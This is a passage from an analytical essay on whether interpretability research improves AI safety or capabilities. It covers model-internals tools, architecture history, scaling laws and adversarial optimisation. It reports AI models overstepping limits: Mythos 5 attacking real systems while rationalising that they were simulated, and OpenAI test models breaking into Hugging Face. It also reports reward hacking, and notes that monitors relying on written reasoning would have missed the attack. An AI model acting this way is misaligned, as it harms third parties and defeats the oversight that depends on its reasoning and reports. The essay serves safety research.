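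- They replayed a decisive moment with stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went on with the harmful actions about as often as before (roughly 45% of the time). It gave up the original plan only when a message stated outright that the target was on the public internet.
- They asked the model whether its actions could do real harm. It acknowledged this 13% of the time in ordinary answers and 27% when they described the question as private.

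Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. The internal evidence supported this conclusion, but less firmly. One tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. In sentences that called the environment simulated, representations of words like "perhaps" were active at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in matched text. The natural language autoencoder gave a "this is real" signal at 44 of the 234 steps (19%) where the model had explicitly called its environment a simulation. There is no matching control figure for the autoencoder, which would be useful because the tool is known to produce false statements.

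The researchers also found signs of rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers to follow-up questions, about 4%. Some descriptions read "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic says this description may just summarise the text, because the model was writing an argument for continuing at that point.

For another of the incidents, involving an unreleased research model, the team did run a check. It asked the model what it would do if its target were certainly real. In 225 answers the model said it would not proceed, but in 210 of these it then carried on anyway. Ten of the 210 showed a stable sign of rationalisation, while answers in which the model accepted that the target was real and stopped showed none. The comparison may be too small to reveal a difference. If it used the 15 answers in which the model promised to stop and did not carry on, one would expect fewer than one of them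 to show the sign even at the same rate.

Anthropic calls the internal evidence weak and inconclusive on its own. It trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than the other methods it used, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It found no single root cause in the training data. Its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe, although it had already used autoencoders in audits of earlier models.

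Still, the incidents give more reason to study models' internals. The model's written reasoning was so misleading that Anthropic's newer monitors, which rely on it, would have missed the Mythos 5 case. A method that doesn't depend on what the model writes would be valuable here, but current tools aren't precise enough to give a conclusive answer.

### Where simpler methods did as well

Some of the most useful results are negative. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested its prediction that sparse autoencoders would help detect harmful intent in user requests. The team trained one set of probes on the autoencoder's features and another directly on the model's raw activations. The prediction failed. The probes trained on raw activations did better on unfamiliar kinds of request and needed much less compute.

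This result counts against the extra step of splitting activations into millions of features before using them. It doesn't favor black-box methods, since both kinds of probe read the model's internals. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary of features might still reveal something unexpected, whereas a probe finds only what someone has already thought to label. But sparse autoencoders didn't help in the Haiku 3.5 audit, where the auditors needed to find something unexpected.

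Other simple methods have done well against trained tools. *Retrieval is Enough* gave a language-model agent a database of activations stored with the texts that produced them. The agent looks up similar activations, guesses what they have in common and tests the guess with a simple probe. This method requires no training, yet it beat activation oracles and agents with sparse autoencoders at discovering and detecting concepts. A good search of a trained tool's training data may therefore recover some of what looks like insight from the tool.

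The most damaging result for activation readers comes from *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and its fellowship programme. An automated pipeline searched for unexpected behaviour that the researchers had not planted in the models, then edited the prompt to see what made the behaviour go away. For example, if a model refused a harmless request, the pipeline might remove the user's job title and check whether the model still refused.

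Prediction agents then estimated the probability that a given edit would change the behaviour. According to *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum post on the same study, the main experiments used Claude Opus 4.8 for this. Some agents saw only the transcript. Others could also query the target model's activations up to five times with one of three tools, including activation oracles and natural language autoencoders. The agents with tools predicted no better than those that only read the transcript.

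The researchers had picked these three tools because each had helped in earlier auditing games, but that success with planted flaws did not carry over to behaviour that arose by itself. One possible reason is that trainers heavily reinforce a planted flaw and train the model not to disclose it, which leaves a strong trace inside the model but little in the text. For ordinary odd behaviour, a capable reader can often work out the likely cause from the transcript. The test allowed only five queries, and it does not show that the tools are useless for audits, where the difficulty is noticing a problem. But if reading a model's activations gave much insight into why it behaves as it does, the agents should have gained at least something.

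Interpretability tools may get better. Activation oracles have tended to guess from the surrounding text instead of reading the activations, and they can give confident but wrong answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift an oracle's score by about ten percentage points either way. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) includes a check for guessing. The oracle receives activations from the same words, but the text before those words varies. If its answer never changes, it is using only the words. Improved oracles did noticeably better on this check.

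Probes, the simplest tools, have the most encouraging recent record. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that they effectively detect sabotage and catch deception that a model does not put into words. One experiment used models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The researchers removed the written reasoning, asked "Did you respond truthfully?", filled in the answer "Yes", and applied a probe to the activations. For a second opinion, they gave the same activations, without the text, to an activation oracle. A monitor like this could cover cases where written reasoning fails, but researchers had again trained the lies into the models. It is not yet known whether the monitor works as well on lies that a model comes up with by itself.

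| Task | Method | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that a model suspects a test | Natural language autoencoder | Written reasoning | Found suspicion on seven evaluations where the reasoning mentioned none, but missed some that was written down |
| Find the cause of a planted flaw without training data | Natural language autoencoder | Other tools, including sparse autoencoders | Autoencoder agents succeeded; sparse autoencoders did not help |
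| Find the same cause with the key documents available | Natural language autoencoder and text search | Text search alone | No gain |
| Audit 56 models with hidden behaviours | Various tools that read internals | Automated, varied prompting | Prompting worked best overall |
| Explain why Mythos 5 attacked real systems | Natural language autoencoder and template lens | Reasoning, follow-up questions and replays | Weak support for what the other methods had shown |
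| Detect harmful requests of unfamiliar kinds | Probes on sparse autoencoder features | Probes on raw activations | Raw activations worked better |
| Predict whether a changed prompt changes behaviour | Three activation-reading tools | Reading the transcript | No gain |

### How much safety rests on this

Cammarata's neuron study illustrates how progress in interpretability differs from progress in safety. The study found one main meaning for most of the sampled neurons in GPT-2 XL. That is a striking scientific result, but the number of neurons people can label doesn't measure how many failures anyone caught. Nanda's objection about neurons that fire together also applies here.

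The argument a developer makes to justify using a dangerous model is a better guide to what safety depends on. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out such an argument for misalignment. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm, and that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that no one has noticed. It also expects monitoring and other barriers to stop much of what remains.

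Anthropic gives four reasons for the claim about unnoticed misalignment. Three are its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training designed to go wrong, and its knowledge of how it trained these models. The fourth is its alignment assessment, a set of pre-release tests in which it has used interpretability tools such as natural language autoencoders. Interpretability therefore supports part of one of the four reasons for this one claim. Anthropic also admits that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes. The Japanese technology outlet ITmedia notes that the company raised its overall rating of this risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August.

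METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, was asked for a second opinion. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

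Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but did neither. With more access, they might have found stronger evidence on either side. Still, their verdict fits the studies. If developers could look inside a model and establish that it had no dangerous aims, its capabilities would matter much less to the argument. At present, looking inside a model lets developers find some problems and sometimes learn that a test result was misleadingly good, but they cannot establish that the model has no problems.

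An argument that depends on limited capabilities also gets weaker as models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the danger that AI could speed up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

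## Has understanding models made them more capable?

If safety currently depends on models' limited capabilities, it matters whether research meant to make AI safe is also making it more capable, a side effect called a capability externality. The fact that an engineering paper cites an interpretability paper doesn't prove that this happened, because the engineers might have built the same thing anyway. If they would have built it six months later without the research, the externality is only that six-month speedup. It also matters how big the improvement was, and whether the insight came from safety researchers or from people who were already trying to build better models.

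### How a model copies a pattern

The best-documented case starts with a finding about the Transformer, the architecture behind most large language models. A Transformer moves information between tokens with components called attention heads. For each token, a head computes a query q, a key k and a value v. It compares the token's query with the keys of all tokens so far, and outputs a weighted average of their values. Leaving out a scaling constant, the output for token i is:

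yᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ)

The better a token's key matches the query, the more of its value the head copies.

Anthropic researchers found that two heads in different layers can work together to continue a repeated pattern. Suppose a story has introduced somebody called Maud Fennimore, and the model has just read "Maud" for the second time. It predicts "Fennimore" in two steps:

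1. A head in an earlier layer copies information from each token to the one after it. The activations at "Fennimore" now also contain the information that "Maud" came just before.
2. A head in a later layer, the induction head, searches for a position that follows an earlier "Maud". It finds "Fennimore" and makes that word more likely to come next.

Induction heads follow the rule [A][B] … [A] → [B], which works for any A and B, including names the model never met in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) argued that these heads might account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to make better predictions as it reads more of a text. The team studied 34 Transformers and switched off heads more than 50,000 times. Induction heads formed during a short period early in training, when the models also became much better at using context.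 When the team changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted to match.

They called this evidence strong for small models made only of attention layers, but only correlational for large ones. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) filled some of the gap by switching off all the induction heads in three models that were learning made-up sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. The one with 3 billion got much worse but stayed above chance, so something else in it was also helping.

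Olsson and colleagues gave safety as their motive for the original work. They hoped reverse-engineering models would help with present and future safety problems, and worried that dangerous abilities might appear as abruptly during training as this one did.

### What H3 took from it

Other researchers soon used the finding to build faster models. Attention is expensive on long texts, because the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. If the text is twice as long, there are about four times as many comparisons, and while writing, the model must keep every earlier key and value in memory. State space models avoid this by compressing everything read so far into a memory x of fixed size, which they update with each new input u:

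xᵢ = Axᵢ₋₁ + Buᵢ

yᵢ = Cxᵢ + Duᵢ

By 2022 these models were very good at audio and similar signals but poor at text. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao et al., 2022) investigated why, using two toy tasks that the induction-head work had linked to in-context learning. In the first, a model read a sequence of 30 random symbols in which a special marker appeared twice, and had to recall the symbol that followed the marker the first time. In the second, called associative recall, it read pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and had to answer "2".

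Existing state space models did badly. Fu and colleagues concluded that they lacked two abilities, remembering what came after a given event and comparing tokens across a text. They designed a new layer, H3, to supply both. Like attention, it computes three signals Q, K and V from the input, but it combines them with two state space models and two multiplications (⊙):

Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

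The first memory, SSM_shift, holds the last few tokens, so when the model reads "2", the "a" before it is still in memory. The first multiplication stores the "2" in the longer-lasting memory, SSM_diag, only if "a" came before it. When "a" appears again, the second multiplication retrieves the "2". These are roughly the two steps of an induction head, carried out by parts that need less computation.

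The table compares the designs on the toy tasks and on text from the web. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. S4D and Gated State Spaces are older state space models.

| Design | Marker task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | not reported |
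| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | – |

H3 alone closed most of the gap to the Transformer, which suggests that the toy tasks had identified a real weakness. But the best model was a hybrid that kept two ordinary attention layers. Gated State Spaces had barely beaten the 5% expected by chance on the marker task, yet with two attention layers it came within 0.2 points of the H3 hybrid, presumably because those layers could do the recall. So in the version people would want to use, the design based on induction heads was only slightly better than one that wasn't.

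Fu and colleagues scaled the hybrid up to 2.7 billion parameters. It had lower perplexity than comparable Transformers, and a 1.3-billion-parameter version generated text up to 2.4 times as fast. They also wrote a faster algorithm for training such models on graphics chips, which was an important part of the project but did not come from interpretability.

### Passing the toy tasks was not enough

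In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) generalised H3. They chose their design using recall and induction tasks "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", which they made harder with larger vocabularies and longer texts. At 335 million parameters, Hyena matched a Transformer's perplexity with 20% less computation. Its layers ran 100 times as fast as a well-optimised attention layer on texts of 64,000 tokens.

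Some of the same Stanford researchers then found that passing the toy tasks was weaker evidence of performance on real text than it had seemed. In *Zoology (Blogpost 1)*, Eyuboglu, Arora and Zhang (2023) describe training 17 language models of different designs and sizes. H3, Hyena and a related design were consistently worse than Transformers on real text. More than 82% of the difference came from one kind of token, the second word of a pair that had already appeared in the text. A Transformer with 70 million parameters predicted those tokens better than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

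The old tests required a model to recall only one item per text, from a tiny vocabulary. Real text requires many recalls at unpredictable places, so the team wrote a harder test called multi-query associative recall. On this test, Hyena and similar models needed wider layers as texts got longer, whereas attention did not. The remedy was to let the input determine which tokens a layer compares.

They made this diagnosis by sorting predictions by whether the word pair had occurred before and comparing the scores, without looking inside any model. They may have learned from the work on induction heads that recall was worth measuring, but associative recall was already an established test. Fu and colleagues took it from a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and others, written before the Transformer existed.

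The same group's next design was Based. *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2024) proved that a model with a running memory needs a number of bits that grows in proportion to the length of the text to solve the harder recall test, so no design with a fixed-size memory can solve it for texts of any length. Based therefore combines a form of attention over the whole text that needs little computation with exact attention over a short window, often just 64 tokens. It generated text up to 24 times as fast as a Transformer with a standard fast implementation. On tasks that need recall, it beat the best rival without full attention by about 6 percentage points. But full attention was still far ahead. On one task, extracting information from documents, a Transformer with 1.3 billion parameters scored 73% and Based scored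 24%.

### Where the idea went

No leading language model with a published design seems to use H3, Hyena or Based, though relatives of these designs have become common in language models. Hyena has done better in biology, where the Arc Institute built its genome model Evo 2 on a Hyena descendant.

One line of descent runs through Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, who merged H3's block with another standard part of the Transformer. They also let the input decide what the memory keeps, an idea they motivated partly with the induction-head task. Later researchers combined the forgetting mechanism of Mamba's successor with the delta rule to make a layer called Gated DeltaNet. Its memory is a table S that should return the value v when multiplied by the key k. For each token, the layer updates the table:

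S ← αS + β(v − αSk)kᵀ

The factor α makes the memory's old contents fade. The term αSk is what the faded memory already returns for this key, so the layer adds only the difference between the new value and αSk, scaled by β. Older linear attention added every new key-value pair in full, so the memory gradually filled with overlapping entries.

*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, October 2025) presented a refined version called Kimi Delta Attention. Its hybrid model did better than a full-attention model trained by the same recipe, needed up to 75% less memory for keys and values, and generated text up to six times as fast with a context of a million tokens. The Chinese company Moonshot AI then used the design in Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters announced in July 2026 (Kimi, 2026). According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, three of every four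 attention layers in the model are of this more efficient kind. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 mixes Gated DeltaNet and full attention in the same proportion. Raschka's *attention mechanism distribution* lists 15 open models with hybrids of this family and another 7 with Mamba or similar layers.

This family of designs is in some of the best open models, though Kimi conceded that K3 trailed the strongest closed ones, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish enough about those models for outsiders to tell what kind of attention they use. MiniMax used linear attention, which needs less compute, in its 01 model but went back to full attention for M2. MiniMax (2025) explained that the cheaper kinds of attention were not yet reliably better than the full kind. Its M3 model uses sparse attention, another way to reduce compute, according to VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3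 model with new sparse attention mechanism*.

Most of this would probably exist even if nobody had discovered induction heads. Linear attention dates from 2020 and its combination with the delta rule from 2021, both before the paper by Olsson and colleagues. Developers also had a strong financial reason to make long texts cheaper to process, and they seem to have settled important details by experiment. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that three teams independently arrived at three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer, and that Qwen3.5's ratio was settled by testing others.

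Full attention also still does the job of induction heads. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that in hybrid models, the layers that need less compute help work out what to look for, while the full attention layers look it up. Developers have mostly kept enough full attention to do this job, rather than giving the other layers the abilities of induction heads.

The toy tasks have lasted better than the architectures. New designs are still tested on them in 2026. *Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026) includes an induction-head test, and *MDN* (2026) uses multi-query recall, which it calls highly predictive of performance on real language. A good test that takes little compute can prevent many failed training runs. Such tests are probably the main contribution of induction heads to capabilities, and that contribution did come from safety researchers, but nobody can measure it reliably. Kimi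 says that all of K3's changes together, including better training data, made training about 2.5 times as efficient as for K2. Induction heads contributed to that gain only through several generations of other people's work, so their share must be much smaller.

### Attention sinks and register tokens

Two other discoveries about what happens inside models have more direct links to current designs.

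In 2023 Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues, mostly at MIT and Meta, wanted language models to handle endless conversations without storing all of them. If they kept only the most recent tokens, the models broke down as soon as the very first tokens dropped out of memory. They looked at the attention weights to see why, and found that many heads put most of their weight on the first few tokens, whatever those were. A head's weights always add up to one, so even when no token is relevant the weight must go somewhere, and the opening tokens are always available. The team called these tokens attention sinks. Keeping four of them, plus a window of recent tokens, let models run stably over millions of tokens, although they still couldn't recall anything that had left the window.

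*LLM Architecture Evolution* (2025) notes that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss has sinks built in as learned numbers instead of tokens. Each head has a number b, which enters the formula for the weights like this:

wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ) / (exp(b) + Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ))

With the extra term, the weights on real tokens can add up to less than one, so a head can in effect attend to nothing. Qwen's models instead use a gate that turns down a head's output after the attention step. The Qwen team found that this nearly eliminates attention sinks.

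A similar puzzle in image models led to register tokens. In 2023, Timothée Darcet and colleagues at Meta and the French institute Inria noticed that a few patches in plain parts of a picture, such as the sky, had abnormally large activations. The models were using these patches to store information about the whole image and had lost the patches' own details. The team added registers, a few spare tokens that belong to no part of the picture. The models used those instead, and the abnormal activations in the patches disappeared. The change had little effect on how well the models classified images, but it made them a good deal better at finding objects. Meta's DINOv3, an image model from 2025, has four registers.

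The insight seems to have mattered more here than in the H3 case. One set of models visibly broke down and the other produced spotty image maps, but these failures alone did not suggest the remedies. In both cases, researchers had to look at the activations or attention weights to find a problem that a small change could fix. The gains are real but limited to stability, memory and certain image tasks. Xiao's group wanted to run long conversations more efficiently, and Darcet's wanted cleaner image features. Because neither discovery came from safety research, neither counts as a capability externality, but both show that looking inside models can improve them.

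### Scaling laws

The most influential product of the theory of deep learning is the scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known early version for language models in 2020. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this one, for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

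L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by limited model size (N), and the third is the loss added by limited data (D). Training takes roughly C = 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed compute budget, a bigger model must be trained on less data. The loss is lowest where αA/N^α = βB/D^β. With the fitted exponents (α = 0.34 and β = 0.28), this means that as the budget grows, model size and data should grow at nearly the same rate.

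DeepMind could check this against its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. With the fitted constants, Gopher's penalty for limited size was about 0.05 and its penalty for limited data was about 0.25, so it was far too large for its data. The team then used about the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its penalties were 0.08 and 0.16, a lower total. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, compared with Gopher's 60%, and needed much less compute to run because it was a quarter of the size. Researchers at Epoch AI later found mistakes in the fitted constants, but the advice to use smaller models and more data held up.

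Scaling laws also let developers predict a result before training the full model. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Developers also use scaling laws to judge new designs, since a design that does well at one small size may fall behind at larger ones. Gu and Dao compared Mamba with Transformers in this way, and the architectures inspired by induction heads had to pass the same test. Kimi's figure of 2.5 is also a claim about scaling efficiency.

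The formula changed how developers used their computing power, though they would surely have built bigger models without it, and much of the gain since 2020 comes from the extra computing power itself. According to the 2020 version, developers should grow the model much faster than the data, and the models of the next two years followed that pattern. They were too large for their data, and training such a model cost millions of dollars. No finding about the inside of a trained model has affected developers' spending as much.

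Scaling laws come from fitting curves to many training runs, and they explain little about why the curves have that shape. Boyle's law similarly related the pressure and volume of a gas long before anyone could explain the relationship in terms of molecules. Someone who reserves the word "theory" for explanations might not count scaling laws as theory.

Five of the ten people who wrote the 2020 scaling-laws paper (Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei) later co-wrote Anthropic's induction-heads paper, which complicates the usual picture of safety and capabilities research as separate camps. If their work on scaling counts as safety research, its side effect on capabilities is far larger than any that interpretability has caused.

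### Copying settings from small models to large ones

A rule for transferring training settings from small models to large ones better qualifies as theory in the strict sense, because its inventors derived it before they used it. The most important setting is usually the learning rate η, the size of each training step. Training is slow if η is too small and unstable if it's too large. Developers can try dozens of values on a small model, but not on one that costs tens of millions of dollars to train. With the standard set-up, the best value changes as the model gets wider.

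Each number in a layer of width n is the sum of n products, each a weight times an activation from the previous layer. The starting weights are random, so the products largely cancel out, and developers can choose those weights to keep the sum at a sensible size. But a training step changes each weight in the direction that moves the sum the right way, so the n changes add up and the sum moves by roughly η × n, where η is the learning rate. In a network ten times as wide, the same learning rate has ten times the effect. To compensate, the learning rate in these layers should shrink as 1/n for the most common training method.

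Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft and OpenAI worked this out for every part of a network in a method called μP. The developer tunes a small model, then uses μP's formulas to adjust the settings for a large one. In 2022 the team tuned a model with 40 million parameters and transferred the settings to one with 6.7 billion. The large model did better than the published GPT-3 model of that size, and all the tuning took only 7% as much compute as one full training run.

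Here the improvement followed directly from the theory, and finding the complete set of formulas by trial and error would have been slow. But developers can choose learning rates without the theory. DeepSeek, for instance, trained many small models, fitted curves to the best learning rates and extrapolated to larger models. So the theory mostly reduces the tuning needed and lowers the risk of a failed run. The original formulas also covered only width, and other researchers extended them to depth. As with Chinchilla's scaling laws, the aim was more efficient training, not safety.

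### Which kind of understanding has contributed more?

Potts makes a stronger case for interpretability than these examples do. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (August 2025), he says that one could make a very long list of improvements that came from interpretability research. His list includes H3, Based and register tokens, but its best entry may be one from 2013, because the finding led so directly to the fix. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus made pictures of what each layer of a leading image classifier responded to, and saw that the first layer was sampling the image too coarsely. They used smaller filters, placed closer together, and got a better classifier.

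Potts also claims that all major innovations derive from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave. He counts informal study as interpretability, even when it relies on intuition and trial, and this would include an engineer noticing something odd in a loss curve. With so broad a definition, the claim is hard to deny but has little bearing on the research that safety groups fund. The narrower question for capability externalities is whether reverse-engineering trained models has led to improvements that others would not soon have found. The examples give only modest evidence that it has.

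Some safety researchers who discussed the H3 paper in 2023 thought it should change few people's minds either way. They pointed out that interpretability had been credited with advances before, but they knew of none that had made it into the best models. They explained this with Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", that simple methods with more computing power tend to beat hand-designed structure. Exceptions, such as attention and the shortcut connections that let information skip layers, are rare.

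They were right about H3 itself, which no leading language model seems to use. Their broader point is a little weaker now that hybrids related to H3 have worked at trillions of parameters. Potts also has a good answer to the bitter lesson, arguing that insight need not lead to elaborate hand-built structure. Researchers who studied how Transformers represent word order replaced a scheme that broke down on long texts with simpler ones that scaled, which helped make today's very long contexts possible.

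The H3 discussion also raised a reason for caution. If few interpretability ideas ever work at scale, a handful of failures is weak evidence that the next one will fail, and a single success could have a very large effect. Outsiders might not hear about that success, because the company behind it would have good reason to keep it secret.

On the public record, the theory of deep learning has contributed much more to capabilities than the study of individual trained models has, mostly because of scaling laws. Without them, the two contributions would be fairly close. This fits the first half of Byrnes's hypothesis, that knowing why training methods work mainly helps capabilities. The evidence for the second half, that knowing a particular model's internals mostly helps safety, is weaker. Developers have used two findings about trained models, attention sinks and registers, to improve their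 products. Using probes in training to reduce hallucination would be a more direct way for interpretability to improve capabilities.

Potts himself thinks the record on safety is weaker than the record on improvements. His example is the 2025 version of GPT-4o that flattered its users excessively. As far as the public knows, people found the problem by watching the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions, without analysing its circuits or features.

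One reason for the difference may be that a capabilities researcher can use a vague or half-wrong insight. Fu and colleagues assumed that recall mattered, built and trained a model on that assumption, and measured its perplexity. If the idea had been wrong, they would have found out within weeks, so they did not need to know whether induction heads explain most in-context learning in large models. Someone who uses an equally uncertain insight to argue that a model has no hidden failures has no such measurement to check it.

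## Why does strong adversarial optimisation change the answer?

Suppose researchers understand a safeguard well enough to remove 90% of its failures. Ordinary users will run into a tenth as many problems. But someone looking for a failure needs to find only one of those that remain, so the value of the improvement against such a person depends on how hard they can search.

### Who or what does the searching

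The searcher can be a person attacking the model, the process that trains it, a developer choosing which version to release, or possibly the model itself.

Human attackers are the best-documented adversaries. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, the terrorist group Boko Haram reportedly trains members to get past models' restrictions, and Russian cybercriminals have also used jailbreaks. By May 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. But the effort required varies widely. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would spend to find a jailbreak that works on over three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The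 estimates range from $58 for the weakest of four leading models to more than $14,000 for the strongest two, for which FAR.AI found no such jailbreak.

Training can make far more attempts than most attackers, and few dispute that it exploits errors in whatever score it uses. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model trained on a proxy reward that favoured certain surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. The features kept shifting in the rewarded direction until the answers reached their length limit.

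Developers also search, often without meaning to, when they revise a model until it passes their tests. Suppose an audit misses a certain flaw 5% of the time and every version of the model has the flaw. If the developer tries 20 versions and the audit's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. This is the weakest of the four searches, because developers can make only a few versions of a large model. But it directly undermines the tests meant to catch the flaw, and outsiders rarely learn how many versions failed first.

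People disagree most about whether models search in pursuit of their own aims. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke into the AI company Hugging Face, which held the answers. Fortune (2026) argued that the models were not pursuing a goal they had chosen, because OpenAI had given them the test and had deliberately removed or reduced the usual safeguards. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the incident mainly as a security problem, but now thinks the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

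Neither account requires the models to have been hiding a lasting aim. Still, the incident leaves little doubt that models can search hard for a way around an obstacle, and a safeguard in their way has to withstand that search whatever caused it. The dispute matters more for predicting which safeguards will come under pressure. A model that only pursues its current task will work against whatever blocks that task. A model with lasting aims would also have a reason to mislead auditors, even when its task was easy.

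### What a tenfold improvement is worth

If a safeguard fails on a share p of inputs, the chance of at least one failure in n independent tries is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table compares a safeguard that fails on 1 input in 10,000 with one that researchers have made ten times as reliable.

| Number of tries | Fails 1 time in 10,000 | Fails 1 time in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (ordinary use) | about 10% | about 1% |
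| 100,000 (a search) | above 99.99% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 (a longer search) | practically 100% | above 99.99% |

The ordinary user's risk falls tenfold, but the searcher's chance of success falls only from near certainty to 63%, and ten times as many tries restore it. If each try costs one cent, near-certain success now costs $10,000 instead of $1,000. This gain in security may be enough to deter a student with a laptop, but not a government.

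This calculation assumes a searcher who guesses blindly, and few do. A lock with four ten-digit wheels has 10,000 combinations, but if each wheel clicks at the right digit, a thief can solve the wheels one at a time and needs at most 40 tries. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that 1,000 random attacks on each of the two weaker models found 63 and 18 widely effective jailbreaks, while 500 attacks guided by experts found 385 and 231, or roughly 12 and 26 times as many per attempt. A tenfold cut in the failure rate would not offset either increase.

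None of the same 1,500 attacks worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so strong safeguards can defeat a guided search of this size. But even after 1,500 failures, the true success rate for attacks of the same kind could still be as high as about 1 in 500.

### Selecting on an imperfect score

A safeguard either holds or fails, but a training process usually selects by a score. Let V be the true value of an answer and X the error in its score, so that the score is V + X. If V and X are independent, normally distributed and centred on zero, the expected true value of an answer with score t is:

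E[V | V + X = t] = t · var(V) / (var(V) + var(X))

Part of a high score reflects the answer's true value and part is error, and on average they contribute in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, an answer that scores 4 has an expected value of 2. If researchers cut the variance of the error to a quarter, the expected value rises to 3.2. In this case, a higher score always means a better answer on average, and reducing the error always helps, however strong the selection. The critics of interpretability would then be wrong, because anything that made the score more accurate would also make it more reliable under strong selection.

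Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that this conclusion depends on the shape of the error's distribution. A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. Financial returns are a standard example. Suppose the error has a heavy tail, the true value V has a sufficiently thinner one, and the two are independent. Under mild technical conditions, the expected V of answers that score at least t falls back to its average over all answers as t grows, so in the limit, selecting for a high score does no better on average than picking an answer at random.

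If the errors in a score are normally distributed, each extra point of error is much less likely than the last, so a very high score probably combines a very good answer with a fairly large error. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a single huge error is more likely than that combination, so the answer behind a very high score is probably ordinary.

A hypothetical grader scores answers perfectly, except that a rare fault adds an enormous bonus, which varies in size and is unrelated to quality. A developer generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If no fault occurs, this is the best answer. If any faults occur, the answer with the biggest bonus wins, and its expected quality is only average. The table gives the winner's expected quality in standard deviations above the average answer.

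| Answers to choose from | No faults | Fault in 1 of 100,000 | Fault in 1 of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With 100 answers, nobody would notice a difference between the three graders. Removing nine faults in ten lets the developer search about ten times as far before quality drops, and raises the best achievable result from 2.9 to 3.5. Beyond that point, quality collapses as completely as it does with the faults left in.

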